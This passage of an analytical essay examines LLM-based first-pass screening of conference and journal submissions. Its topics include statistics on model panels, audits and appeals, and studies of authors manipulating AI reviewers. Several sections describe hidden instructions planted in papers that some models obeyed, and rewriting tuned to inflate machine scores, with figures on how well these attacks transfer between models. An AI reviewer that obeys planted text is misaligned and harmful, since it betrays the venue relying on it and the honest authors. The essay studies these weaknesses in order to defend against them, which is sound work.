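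They are not immune, though. Yang and colleagues describe one paper whose score rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold, although it still tested the same five methods on the same two datasets. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared, and the ratings rose for soundness and contribution as well as presentation. The researchers chose this example for illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a large change happens.

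The study's own check also casts some doubt on whether the science stayed the same. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which. By the study's threshold, only 20 pairs kept the same scientific content. The annotators found the methods and experimental setups nearly identical, but gave the conclusions and main claims an average similarity score of 0.97 out of 2.

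Yang and colleagues regard this as a difference of framing, which seems too generous. A paper's main claims are part of its scientific content, and reviewers are supposed to check whether the evidence supports them. The experiment shows that scores can rise without new evidence, but it does not quite show that they rise when the paper's claims stay the same.

Keeping the venue's model secret would help somewhat. On the subset used for this test, the average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 points when the model judging a paper was different from the one that had guided its rewriting. Gains for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.13 to 1.93. Papers rewritten for ICLR's review form also gained 0.60 points under the NeurIPS form and 0.53 under ICML's, both on six-point scales. Relative to the length of the scale, these gains are only slightly smaller than the 1.20 points under ICLR's own form.

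Resistance to hidden instructions doesn't seem to make a model resistant to rewriting. GPT-5.4-mini rarely obeyed hidden text in the ICLR 2025 papers discussed in the previous section, but Gal found that rewording the abstract raised its ratings by 0.88 points out of ten. Gemini 3 Flash, which was easy to influence with hidden text, raised its ratings by 1.31. The process took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper. None of these experiments included the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models, which are harsher than some of their predecessors, but it's unclear whether they are harder to sway.

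### Whether clear rejections get through

None of this research directly tests clear rejections. The preprints in the repackaging study had no human verdicts. The researchers also had several models screen the candidates and kept only papers with a sound core, no fatal flaws and scores in a moderate range. This last filter removed about four in five of the remaining candidates, including the very low scorers. The papers left are closer to borderline rejections than to clear ones.

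"Borderline" may still slightly overstate the preprints' quality. Sonnet 4 gave the unaltered versions an average score of 3.80, well below its 5.14 average for rejected ICLR papers, so they were apparently weak, though not hopeless. After rewriting, they scored about as well as an ordinary rejected paper.

Yang and colleagues found that when a paper's faults lay in thin evidence, such as tests on a single dataset, its score rose at first and then leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. That is just below 6, where the acceptance side of ICLR's scale begins, so the models' scores still partly reflected the missing experiments.

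The limit does little to protect a first pass that rejects only the lowest scores, though it would reassure a venue that used machine scores to accept papers. If the 64 ICLR papers are typical, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and 27.4% of submissions are accepted, the cutoff for the lowest fifth would be about 4.5 with Sonnet 4 and 4.7 with Sonnet 4.5. A paper whose score leveled off at 5.0 would already be above both cutoffs. The average paper in the repackaging study would move from about the 7th percentile of submissions to the 44th with Sonnet 4, and from the 9th to the 41st with Sonnet 4.5.

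These percentiles are rough because they come from 64 papers that the models may have seen in training, and preprints may differ from conference submissions. But they show why a low cutoff is easier to pass than an acceptance threshold, since a paper only has to look ordinary rather than good to get through the first pass.

A small gain could have the same result with AIPR, whose scores are tightly bunched. Two more points would have moved a paper that scored 62 in the 300-paper test out of the lowest band. None of these experiments included AIPR, so it is unknown whether rewriting can add two points to an AIPR score.

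The ACL experiment reports separate results for papers that humans had rejected. Most of those papers had only one review, so it is impossible to tell which ones a full panel would have rejected. The larger effect on rejected papers is concerning, but it could come mostly from competent papers that narrowly missed acceptance.

If a venue rejects a fixed share of submissions, rewriting also harms authors who don't do it. Suppose a conference rejects the lowest 4,000 of 20,000 papers, and 1,000 weak papers avoid rejection through rewriting. The conference then rejects another 1,000 papers from just above the old cutoff, where more of the papers are good. If these papers resemble AIPR's second-lowest band, the conference would otherwise have accepted about 100 of them. Using a fixed score as the cutoff would prevent these false rejections, but the conference would then have to send 1,000 more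 papers to reviewers.

### Better papers or only better scores

One could reply that rewriting improves papers, so they deserve higher scores. Many manuscripts are hard to follow, and authors who write in a second language may benefit most from rewriting. If a machine reviewer rejects a good study because the prose is confusing, rewriting corrects the mistake.

Baumann and colleagues agree that LLMs can improve grammar and readability, but argue that an automatic rewrite adds no experiments and caters to the machine reviewer's preferences, with no author checking whether the new text is true. They also found that rewriting made abstracts and introductions more alike, which could put unusual papers at a disadvantage if everyone did it. Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can earn a better review, but argue that clarity can't explain why a reviewer would start praising the breadth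 of experiments that hadn't changed.

That argument is persuasive for the single paper it describes, but it doesn't show how much of the average gain was deserved. The same edits may have made a paper both easier to read and more boastful.

Evidence from one journal suggests that heavy use of AI does not generally make papers clearer. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports on an analysis of 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. By the end of the period, most submissions showed some use of AI. Papers that a detector rated as having more machine-written text were harder to read and more likely to be rejected. This is a correlation, and authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more. Carefully revising a finished paper could also have different results from letting a model write most of it.

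Machine scores alone can't resolve the dispute. Human reviewers would have to rate the original and rewritten versions of the same papers, which none of these studies had them do. The annotators in the repackaging study judged whether the two versions had the same content, not whether either deserved acceptance. Hatzel and colleagues call for an experiment with human reviewers, although they consider comparable human reviews virtually impossible to obtain after the fact.

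A conference could plan in advance to have three reviewers rate the original of each of 100 papers and three others rate the rewritten version, without knowing which they had. If ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average difference between versions would have a standard error of about 0.12, small enough to detect a gain of 0.45 easily. This would take 600 reviews, less than 1% of the 75,800 that ICLR 2026 collected. The organizers would need to get authors' consent and exclude papers that reviewers might already have seen online.

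If human ratings rose as much as machine ratings, the rewriting would have improved the papers according to the people whose judgment the first pass is meant to predict. If only the machine ratings rose, the extra papers that passed would be false passes. The result could differ between borderline papers and clear rejections, so the sample would need enough of both.

A venue can run the automated half of this experiment without recruiting any reviewers. It could take papers that its panels clearly rejected in a previous year, have an LLM rewrite them without changing the evidence, and count how many move out of the lowest fifth of the automated scores. It should also score the originals again, since some would move out by chance.

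## Repeated scoring and combined scores as a safeguard

A venue that distrusts a single machine score can collect more, either by running one model several times or by using several different models. These methods correct different errors, though people often treat them as the same safeguard.

When a model scores a weak paper too highly, the error may be random, and another run would probably not repeat it. It may come from a quirk of that model, such as a bias toward a certain topic, which every run would repeat but another model might not share. Or it may be a mistake that most models make. Averaging several runs of one model reduces only random error, while averaging several models also reduces the effect of quirks that differ between them. Neither method corrects an error that all the models share.

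Shared errors can be large. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that almost all the open-weight models it tested were too generous, with mean scores between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10. Averaging those models' scores would not reduce this bias. A venue that rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of papers could tolerate inflated scores because it uses only their ranking, but it could still fail to reject weak papers if the models all overrated the same ones.

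### Running one model several times

Averaging *k* independent runs divides the standard deviation of a paper's score by √k. In the AIPR study, repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 2.8 points with the one-paragraph prompt and 0.7 with AIPR. The average of 16 runs of the one-paragraph prompt would therefore be about as steady as one run of AIPR, since 2.8 ÷ √16 = 0.7. Averaging might also make the one-paragraph prompt more accurate. Its AUROC was 0.80 on the 100 papers where AIPR reached 0.87, and noise probably explains part of the gap, though Georgantas did not test this.

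The paper in the earlier example averages 62 against a threshold of 63.5. Its scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so it passes 30% of the time on one run. The mean of five runs has a standard deviation of about 1.25, which lowers the pass rate to 12%. Averaging five runs also lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting a better paper, one that averages 65, from 30% to 12%.

At the AAAI-26 price of less than a dollar per paper, reviewing 20,000 papers five times each would cost under $100,000. Much of that money would be spent on papers too far from the threshold for a rerun to change their verdict. A venue could save most of it by rescoring only the papers near the threshold, but it would have to include papers on both sides. Rescoring only those that failed would let some weak papers through by luck and would never catch weak papers that had already passed by luck.

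No number of runs would correct a steady mistake like the 77 points that AIPR gave the rejected circuit-design paper.

### What a second model adds

If every score has variance σ² and each pair of scores has correlation *r*, then

variance of the mean of k scores = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With a correlation of 0, this is σ² ÷ k, the same as for independent runs. With a correlation of 1, it stays at σ² however many scores the venue collects. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of reviewers, meaning how many independent reviewers would produce an equally steady average:

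effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, close to the 0.48 in earlier work. (AIPR's four criterion scores have the same average correlation, but that is between criteria, not reviewers.) At 0.49, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reviewers (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.49)), and a thousand are equivalent to about two.

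This figure only illustrates the formula, because 0.49 is a correlation of scores, not of errors. If two reviewers judged every paper perfectly, their scores would have a correlation of 1, and the formula would count them as one reviewer. A panel's value depends on how often its members are wrong about the same papers. Measuring that requires a right answer for each paper, and nobody seems to have done it for paper screening.

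Researchers have measured shared errors on tasks with clearer answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

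Kohli also found that the best single model matched or beat the whole panel on all three main datasets. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a venue would have to identify the best model in advance, and at least two of the datasets had different best models. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among weaker models and less among strong ones when judging which of two chatbot responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4.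 Individually they were right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so using two extra models raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

Using models from different companies may therefore protect a venue less than it expects. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another. Errors overlapped much less between leading and small models, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models made more errors. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

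The same trade-off would arise with papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared machine scores with average human scores on 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human scores, and another's had −0.01. If the two models' scores were independent and equally spread out, their average would have a correlation of about 0.43 with the human scores, lower than the better model alone. A venue should therefore test each model against past decisions before including it in a combined score.

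### Whether AI reviewers agree too much

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers lack the variety that makes it useful to have several human reviewers. They converted reviews into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording, and measured how similar the vectors were. For 60 ICLR papers, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when humans wrote them and 0.88 when AI reviewers did.

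AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were. Average similarity was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.65 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The difference was much smaller among the reviews that ICLR 2026 received, where average similarity was 0.486 for fully machine-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

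The difference grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't explain it. Similar wording still doesn't prove similar judgment, and two reviewers who find the same fatal flaw should write similar reviews. But questions that fit almost any paper are poor evidence that a model has found a particular paper's flaws.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread over many people and partly cancel when a committee combines their reviews, while AI errors are centralized and tend to go in the same direction. They are responding to the objection that it is odd to fault machines for agreeing when human reviewers are noisy too.

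Their own numbers allow a rough check. In the 60-paper sample, the correlation was 0.14 between two human scores, 0.15 between an AI score and a human one, and 0.49 between two AI scores. Suppose each human score consists of a view that human reviewers share plus independent noise. The table gives estimates of how closely a panel's average score would follow that shared view.

| Reviewers averaged | Correlation for human panel | Correlation for AI panel |
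|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

On this estimate, one AI reviewer is about as good as one human, which supports the reply. But the AI panel hardly improves after the first few members and could never exceed 0.57, while the human panel keeps improving. The comparison favors humans because their common view is the standard. Correlations from 60 papers are also imprecise. Other estimates of agreement between human reviewers are higher. Hatzel and colleagues found 0.26 in their own data, and cite 0.55 for the 2014 NeurIPS experiment after a correction for how strictly each reviewer used the scale.

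Variety among reviewers matters less in a first pass than in full review. Authors benefit from full reviewers who notice different things, but a first pass only has to identify papers that any panel would reject. Agreement between models is harmful at this stage if they all reject a good paper.

### Experiments with real submissions

Sahu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of combined verdicts on papers. Their panel was one model, gpt-oss-120b, playing reviewers with different temperaments. The table shows how often each method matched ICLR's decisions on the 1,963 papers described earlier.

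| Method | Share of decisions matched |
|---|---|
| Best single simulated reviewer | 71.9% |
| Majority of the best three | 71.2% |
| Majority of all | 75.1% |
| Average of all | 64.8% |
| Simulated area chair, reading the best three | 74.8% |
| Simulated area chair, reading all | 81.8% |

A majority vote of the whole panel scored about three points higher than the best member, while averaging scored seven points lower. Extreme members probably caused the loss. One accepted nearly everything and another rejected nearly everything, and such a reviewer can shift an average a long way but has only one vote in a majority.

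The simulated area chair did best, but besides combining verdicts, it read a simulated reply from the authors, checked the reviewers' claims against the manuscript, and discarded those it could not support. Its 81.8% result therefore doesn't show how well combining scores works by itself. The area chair's accuracy was also sensitive to which reviewers it combined, falling from 74.8% to 61.2% when the researchers added a base configuration to the best three.

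Sahu and colleagues also did not test a majority vote over repeated runs of a single reviewer, so the three-point gain could come from the reviewers' different temperaments or simply from combining more verdicts. The second explanation is plausible because, in the chatbot experiment, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompts shared errors just as much as judges with the same prompt.

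*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) also favors combining reviews. Its Automated Reviewer performed best overall when it used OpenAI's o4-mini and merged five reviews into one. But its verdicts still depended on the prompt. With a prompt for a top conference, it rated three machine-written papers below the acceptance threshold, including one that an ICLR workshop had accepted. It rated that paper above the threshold only after the researchers adjusted the prompt for a workshop.

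The best evidence on the lowest-scoring papers is a by-product of the AIPR test. The test's two models had a correlation of 0.81 between their scores on the 100 papers both rated, so by the formula they count as 1.1 reviewers. The published percentages imply that 22 of those papers were in the smaller model's lowest band and that 13 of the 22 were also in the larger model's lowest fifth. ICLR had rejected every paper in the larger model's lowest band, so requiring both models to agree would apparently have produced no false rejections. But the larger model alone would also have produced none, and 13 papers is a very small sample.

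No published experiment appears to have compared a panel of models from different companies with the panel's best single model at identifying clear rejections. Boos proposes a three-model screen but has not yet piloted it.

### Any, most or all

A venue that runs a model several times can also count verdicts instead of averaging scores. It could pass a paper if any run passes it, if most do, or only if all do. The table compares these rules over five independent runs for three papers: a weak paper with a 10% chance of passing any single run, a good paper with a 90% chance, and a weak paper whose authors have raised its chance to 60% by manipulation.

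| Paper | Chance per run | Passes if any run passes | Passes if most do | Passes if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
| Good | 90% | almost 100% | 99% | 59% |
| Weak, manipulated | 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |

Majority voting works very well for the two honest papers. Accepting a paper if any run passes it lets through two in five weak papers. Requiring every run to pass stops the weak paper but also rejects 41% of good papers, which would be unacceptable if nobody checked the rejections.

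Majority voting raises the manipulated paper's chance of passing from 60% on a single run to 68% with five runs, and would raise it to 85% with 25. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it counters manipulation only while the paper's chance of passing a single run stays below half. If the manipulation had raised that chance only to 40%, a vote of five would have cut it to 32%.

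Raising a paper's chance of passing from 10% to 60% takes a score gain of about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. That is easy if the model's scores vary little from run to run. In the repackaging experiment by Yang and colleagues, rewriting raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by about five standard deviations on average, even though each score was already the mean of three runs.

The table also assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of error. A screen that passes 10% of weak papers may pass each one in one run out of ten, or it may pass the same tenth of them in every run and never pass the rest. Voting changes nothing in the second case. With a screen as consistent as AIPR, most errors probably recur from run to run.

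Small details of a rule can matter as much as the choice between any, most and all. Under Boos's proposal, authors can agree in advance to let three models reject a paper without a human reading it. The models reject it if at least two score it below 3.5 out of 5 on the same criterion. Boos intends the two-of-three condition to prevent one model's unusually low score from causing a rejection, but there are four criteria, and failing any one is enough. If each model had a 20% chance of scoring a decent paper below 3.5 on each criterion, and all the scores were independent, the rule would reject that paper 36% of the time. Boos describes the thresholds as provisional, and in this case the 3.5 threshold would need to be lower.

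### Manipulating a panel

Using different models should protect against manipulation better than rerunning one model, because text tuned to one model may not work on another. It helps less if the manipulation transfers well between models.

The table gives the results for each pair of models in the transfer test by Yang and colleagues. Its last column is the gain that a panel averaging all three models would have given.

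| Model used to guide the rewriting | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Averaged over the three rows, rewriting raises the panel's score by 1.06 points and the score from the model that guided it by 1.42, so the panel removes only about a quarter of the effect. Two of the panel's members are versions of Claude, and a more varied panel might do better. On the other hand, these authors tuned their papers to a single model. Nobody seems to have tested papers tuned to a whole panel, which authors could do by asking several chatbots for feedback.

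Gains also varied a lot by scoring model. Sonnet 4 raised its scores by 0.93 points for papers that the program had rewritten to suit GPT-5-mini, more than GPT-5-mini did. A paper tuned to one model can thus gain more from another that is easier to manipulate, and adding such a model to a panel could make the panel easier to manipulate than the more resistant model alone.

Hidden instructions transfer less predictably. In the experiments described earlier, text tuned against Gemini swayed GPT-5, but text tuned against DeepSeek had little effect on it. Manipulated figures can also transfer. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) altered figures to raise the scores of one image-reading model and found that they also produced large increases with models the attacker had never used. All of these models had about seven billion parameters. The study also tested figures made on such models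 against models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Even these are probably smaller than the models a large conference would choose, so the result may not hold there.

A venue can't judge this risk from how well its models agree on honest papers. Hossain and colleagues simulated attacks that affected only some members of a panel. The measured correlation between the members' errors sometimes fell, which made the panel look more independent, while its majority verdicts became less reliable. A panel with two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 could fail this way because the Gemini models, which often followed hidden text, could outvote GPT-5.4, which rarely did.

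If the venue knows which members are vulnerable, it can give more weight to support from the others. Hossain and colleagues found that this worked better than discounting correlated votes when errors were concentrated in a subgroup, and worse when most of the panel erred together. They recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to choose the rule. A conference could use past submissions that were clear rejections, in both their original and manipulated forms.

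An unusually wide gap between models' scores might also suggest that a paper was tuned to one of them. A paper rewritten to suit Sonnet 4 gained 1.7 points more from that model than from GPT-5-mini. But scores also differ widely on papers that weren't tuned, so a venue that investigated every wide gap would mostly investigate authors who had done nothing wrong.

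## Human re-review, random audits and appeals

A venue needs people to read some of the papers to catch mistakes that all the models make, because adding more models can't reveal them. The errors these readers find depend on which papers they read.

| Check | Papers that people read | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading rejections | Every paper the first pass rejects | False rejections | All false passes |
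| Random audit | A sample of those papers | The rate of false rejections | Most individual false rejections and all false passes |
| Appeals | Rejected papers whose authors object | False rejections that authors contest | False rejections that authors accept, and all false passes |
| Comparing machine scores with later human ones | Papers that pass | False passes and signs of manipulation | False rejections |

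Re-reading, audits and appeals cover only rejected papers. If an author successfully manipulates the first pass, the paper passes, so a venue could re-read every rejection for years without finding a case of successful manipulation. Appeals don't reveal these cases either, because authors don't appeal when their papers pass.

### What a random audit can establish

In an audit, the venue picks rejected papers at random and sends them to full human review as if they had passed. The share that reviewers accept is an estimate of the false rejection rate.

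An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors among *n* papers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the error rate were higher than 3/n, the audit would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. An audit of 300 papers that finds no errors therefore bounds the error rate at 1% with 95% confidence. The bound is 3% for 100 papers and about 10% for 30.

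If AIPR's estimated precision of 95.7% is right, 4.3% of rejections are wrong. A random sample of 100 rejections would then have only about a 1% chance of including no wrong ones, so finding none would be good evidence that the true error rate is below 4.3%. A sample of 20 would have a 42% chance of including none, so finding none would be weak evidence.

The conference in the earlier example rejects 4,000 papers unread. An audit of 300 of them would find about 13 false rejections. The 95% confidence interval for the share of rejections that are false would be about 2.5% to 7%, or 100 to 290 papers. At four reviews per paper, the audit would take 1,200 reviews, 7.5% of the 16,000 that the screen saves. That seems a reasonable amount of work, but the audit would rescue only those 13 of the roughly 170 papers falsely rejected.

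The arithmetic holds only if auditors recognize good papers. If they know that the machine rejected a paper, they may look for reasons to agree. If they missed half of the false rejections, the bound would double, and finding none in 300 papers would show only that the rate was below 2%. The venue should therefore mix audited papers with ordinary submissions and not tell reviewers or area chairs which are which.

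A second NeurIPS committee accepted about 15% of the papers the first had rejected, so even a blind panel's verdict on one paper is uncertain. An audit can estimate how many rejected papers an ordinary panel would accept, but it can't prove that any one rejection was a mistake. A venue might also want to separately count the rejected papers that auditors agree are strong, because losing those does the most harm.

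### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

False rejections are probably most common just below the threshold. In the AIPR test, ICLR had accepted 10% of the papers in the lowest band and 23% of those in the next. An audit can use this pattern by dividing the rejections into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others.

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 rejected papers are close to the threshold and 12% of them are false rejections, while the rate among the other 3,000 is 1.7%. The overall rate is again about 4.3%. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 75 papers near the threshold and about 13 false rejections in total. If the venue instead sampled 150 papers from each group, it would find about 21.

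The venue can't just divide 21 by 300, which would give 7%, because papers near the threshold are overrepresented. It has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of all rejections:

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 1.7% = 4.3%

In this example, the stratified estimate is also about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 380 papers. The advantage depends on guessing correctly where the errors are. If the model scores a certain kind of good paper far below the threshold, some false rejections will be in that range, so the venue should never stop sampling there.

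It also makes sense to divide the papers by research area, because AIPR's average scores for interpretability and safety papers were low compared with their acceptance rates. But each area needs its own sample, and finding no errors in thirty papers from one field would still be compatible with wrongly rejecting one in ten.

### Looking for manipulation among the passes

If a conference sends every paper that passes automated screening to full review, it can compare the machine's scores with the reviewers' without commissioning extra reviews. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for journals in *Fighting Fire with Fire*: monitoring for unusual divergence between the AI's comments and the reviewers' later assessments.

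Disagreement between the machine and human reviewers about a single paper is weak evidence of manipulation. In the AIPR test, 15 of the 150 rejected papers scored 72 or more. At ICLR's acceptance rate, a conference with 20,000 submissions would have about 4,000 papers scoring that high. Its reviewers would reject about 1,450 of them, or 37%, and most of those rejected papers' high scores would be ordinary machine mistakes.

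The overall rejection rate is more informative. If 500 other weak papers reached the top band through manipulation, reviewers would reject 44% of the band instead of 37%, a much larger change than chance would produce among so many papers. The comparison would not identify the 500 papers, but the venue could start by looking for hidden text in the files with the widest gaps. A new model version could also change the rate, so the venue should rescore a fixed set of old papers to rule that out.

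This method would probably detect hidden instructions more easily than it would detect rewriting. Hidden text pushed some models' scores close to the maximum, and a bad paper with a score that high stands out once people have read it. A rewritten paper may only move from the lowest fifth to the middle, where reviewers reject most papers anyway.

Human reviewers can also miss what the machine missed. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Some "human" scores may also be influenced by a machine. In a sample of ICML 2026 reviews that Kim and colleagues tested, the detector Pangram classified only 52% as human-written for papers under the no-LLM policy and 37% for the rest. If a reviewer's chatbot scores the same rewritten prose higher, as the first pass did, the human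 score rises too and the gap between the two scores disappears.

A journal that dropped routine human reviews would lose this comparison unless it commissioned full human reviews for a random sample of both passed and rejected papers.

### Whether reviewers follow the machine

All of these checks work better if people form their own view of a paper, but evidence from other kinds of work suggests that they often don't. Bhargava and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people frequently adopted wrong AI recommendations on tasks they could do perfectly without help, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with a system that an institution had endorsed. People conformed less when they thought the decision had serious real-life consequences, which may make reviewers somewhat less likely to conform.

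There is little direct evidence from peer review. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a feasibility study in which four people read the same AI critique of an ICLR 2025 paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average hardly changed, but the ratings were much closer together. This is consistent with the critique anchoring everyone's judgment, though four people and one paper are far too few to rule out chance.

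All four found the task easier than a full review, which makes the method both attractive and worrying. The AI found no problems when it checked its own critique, but it flagged several in human-written critiques.

A larger set of data comes from reviewers who chose to use LLMs on their own. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites matched comparisons in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers. The researchers inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, and reviewers who use LLMs may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't control for.

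The randomized experiment at ICML 2026 found that allowing reviewers limited LLM use had almost no effect on acceptance rates or average scores. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors accepted limited LLM use by reviewers and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the no-LLM policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the limited-use policy. On 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07.

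Many reviewers ignored the policy, which makes these results less reassuring. Among the randomized reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed behavior in only 13% of reviews, LLM use could have raised or lowered those scores by about half a point without the experiment detecting it. The post-conference survey suggests a difference in use of 69 percentage points, which would reduce the possible undetected effect to about 0.1 points. The true difference is probably between these two estimates, since a reviewer can use an LLM without leaving traces in the text.

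The experiment also didn't test an automated first pass. Even the permissive policy barred reviewers from asking an LLM to judge the paper, and nobody saw an official score. The results therefore can't show how a reviewer would respond if the conference told them its system had given the paper 78 out of 100.

Two other experiments were under way in 2026, and neither conference appears to have published results by early December. NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no assistance, an LLM they could use freely, or an LLM with structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The comparison should show whether assistance improves reviews, and the logs may show how much reviewers rely on it. But the reviewers choose what to ask the LLM, so the experiment won't measure the effect of an unrequested verdict.

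The experiment at EMNLP, a computational-linguistics conference, can't measure automation bias. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* states that the AI reviews will play no part in decisions, and Baumann and colleagues report that only authors see them, after the rebuttal period. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a voluntary survey about the reviews' usefulness and accuracy, but doesn't mention random assignment.

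A direct test of whether the first-pass score influences reviewers would show it to randomly chosen reviewers of each paper and hide it from the others. If it does, ratings from the reviewers who saw the score should be closer to it. Bhargava and colleagues propose this kind of holdout for AI reports. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to hide the score or, like AAAI, not to produce one.

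### A screen that can't reject by default

Boos's design for a health-sciences journal, published in August 2026, goes further in separating human reviewers from the machine assessments. Three open-weight models run on the journal's own computers and score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A paper passes if its overall mean is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. The three human reviewers know that the paper passed but never see the scores, the critiques or the threshold. Only the editor sees both the machine and human assessments.

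By default, the models can't issue a final rejection. They return a failing paper to its authors with feedback, and every paper that the authors don't withdraw eventually reaches a person. The only exception, described in the previous section, is for authors who opt in to rejection without a human reader. Boos hypothesizes that some authors would prefer this because nobody would witness the rejection.

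Nobody has tested the design on real manuscripts. Boos cites a study in which the best of five open-weight models put only 35% of 200 transplantation manuscripts in the right quartile of journal quality, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Boos proposes first running the whole system on accepted, rejected and deliberately manipulated papers, then comparing it with AI-only and human-only review in a live trial.

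Two features could cause trouble even if the models were better. First, returning papers with detailed machine feedback lets authors revise until they pass, and the experiments on rewriting suggest that many could do so without improving the research. Second, the journal would use logs of scores and justifications to audit the opt-in rejections, so that nobody has to read the papers. Auditors could see from the logs that the models reject papers from one subfield unusually often, but they would have to read the papers to find out whether those rejections were wrong.

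### A report that authors can answer

Under the proposal by Bhargava and colleagues, published in *Management Science*, the journal's AI tool writes a report on every submission but may not recommend acceptance or rejection. The authors then either withdraw the paper or write a short response. They can't revise the manuscript at this stage. Human reviewers then receive the paper, the report and the response.

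The response lets authors correct a misreading of a table before it influences a reviewer. It also carries some risk, because a confident reply without new evidence raised machine scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Here the reply goes to people, who may be harder to sway.

Bhargava and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. Each reviewer's final rating mixes the reviewer's own view with the AI report, giving the report a weight *w*. If the AI's error has variance *a*, each reviewer's own error has variance *h*, and there are *m* reviewers, then

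variance of the panel's error = w² × a + (1 − w)² × h ÷ m

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because everyone reads the same AI report. In one example, three unassisted reviewers have a panel variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who split the same total time and give the AI report a weight of 20% have a variance of 0.463, even though the AI alone is less accurate than any of the reviewers.

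This improvement is small and depends on how much weight the reviewers give the report. With the same numbers, two assisted reviewers do better than three unassisted ones only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%. Giving the report to all three reviewers would lower the variance to 0.385, so the benefit comes from adding another opinion, not from having fewer reviewers.

The model also assumes that the AI's errors are as likely to be too harsh as too generous. Manipulation violates that assumption because it pushes reports in the author's favor. The model therefore can't be used to predict how the workflow would perform when authors tune their papers to the journal's AI.

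### Appeals and the NeurIPS detector

Authors can appeal a rejection, and they often know things about their paper that a model missed. Suppose 170 of 4,000 rejections are wrong, and half of those authors appeal, along with a fifth of the others. The venue would receive about 850 appeals, and 10% would be justified. That is more than twice the rate in a random sample of rejections, but half of the false rejections would still stand. The authors who don't appeal may be the least experienced or the least confident, so a low number of successful appeals is not evidence that the screen is accurate.

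NeurIPS limited appeals in a related case in 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of presenting new results, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The chairs checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector. They reported desk-rejecting 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and said these rejections were "not subject to appeal under standard circumstances". For another 123 papers, they asked for evidence that the authors had followed the rule.

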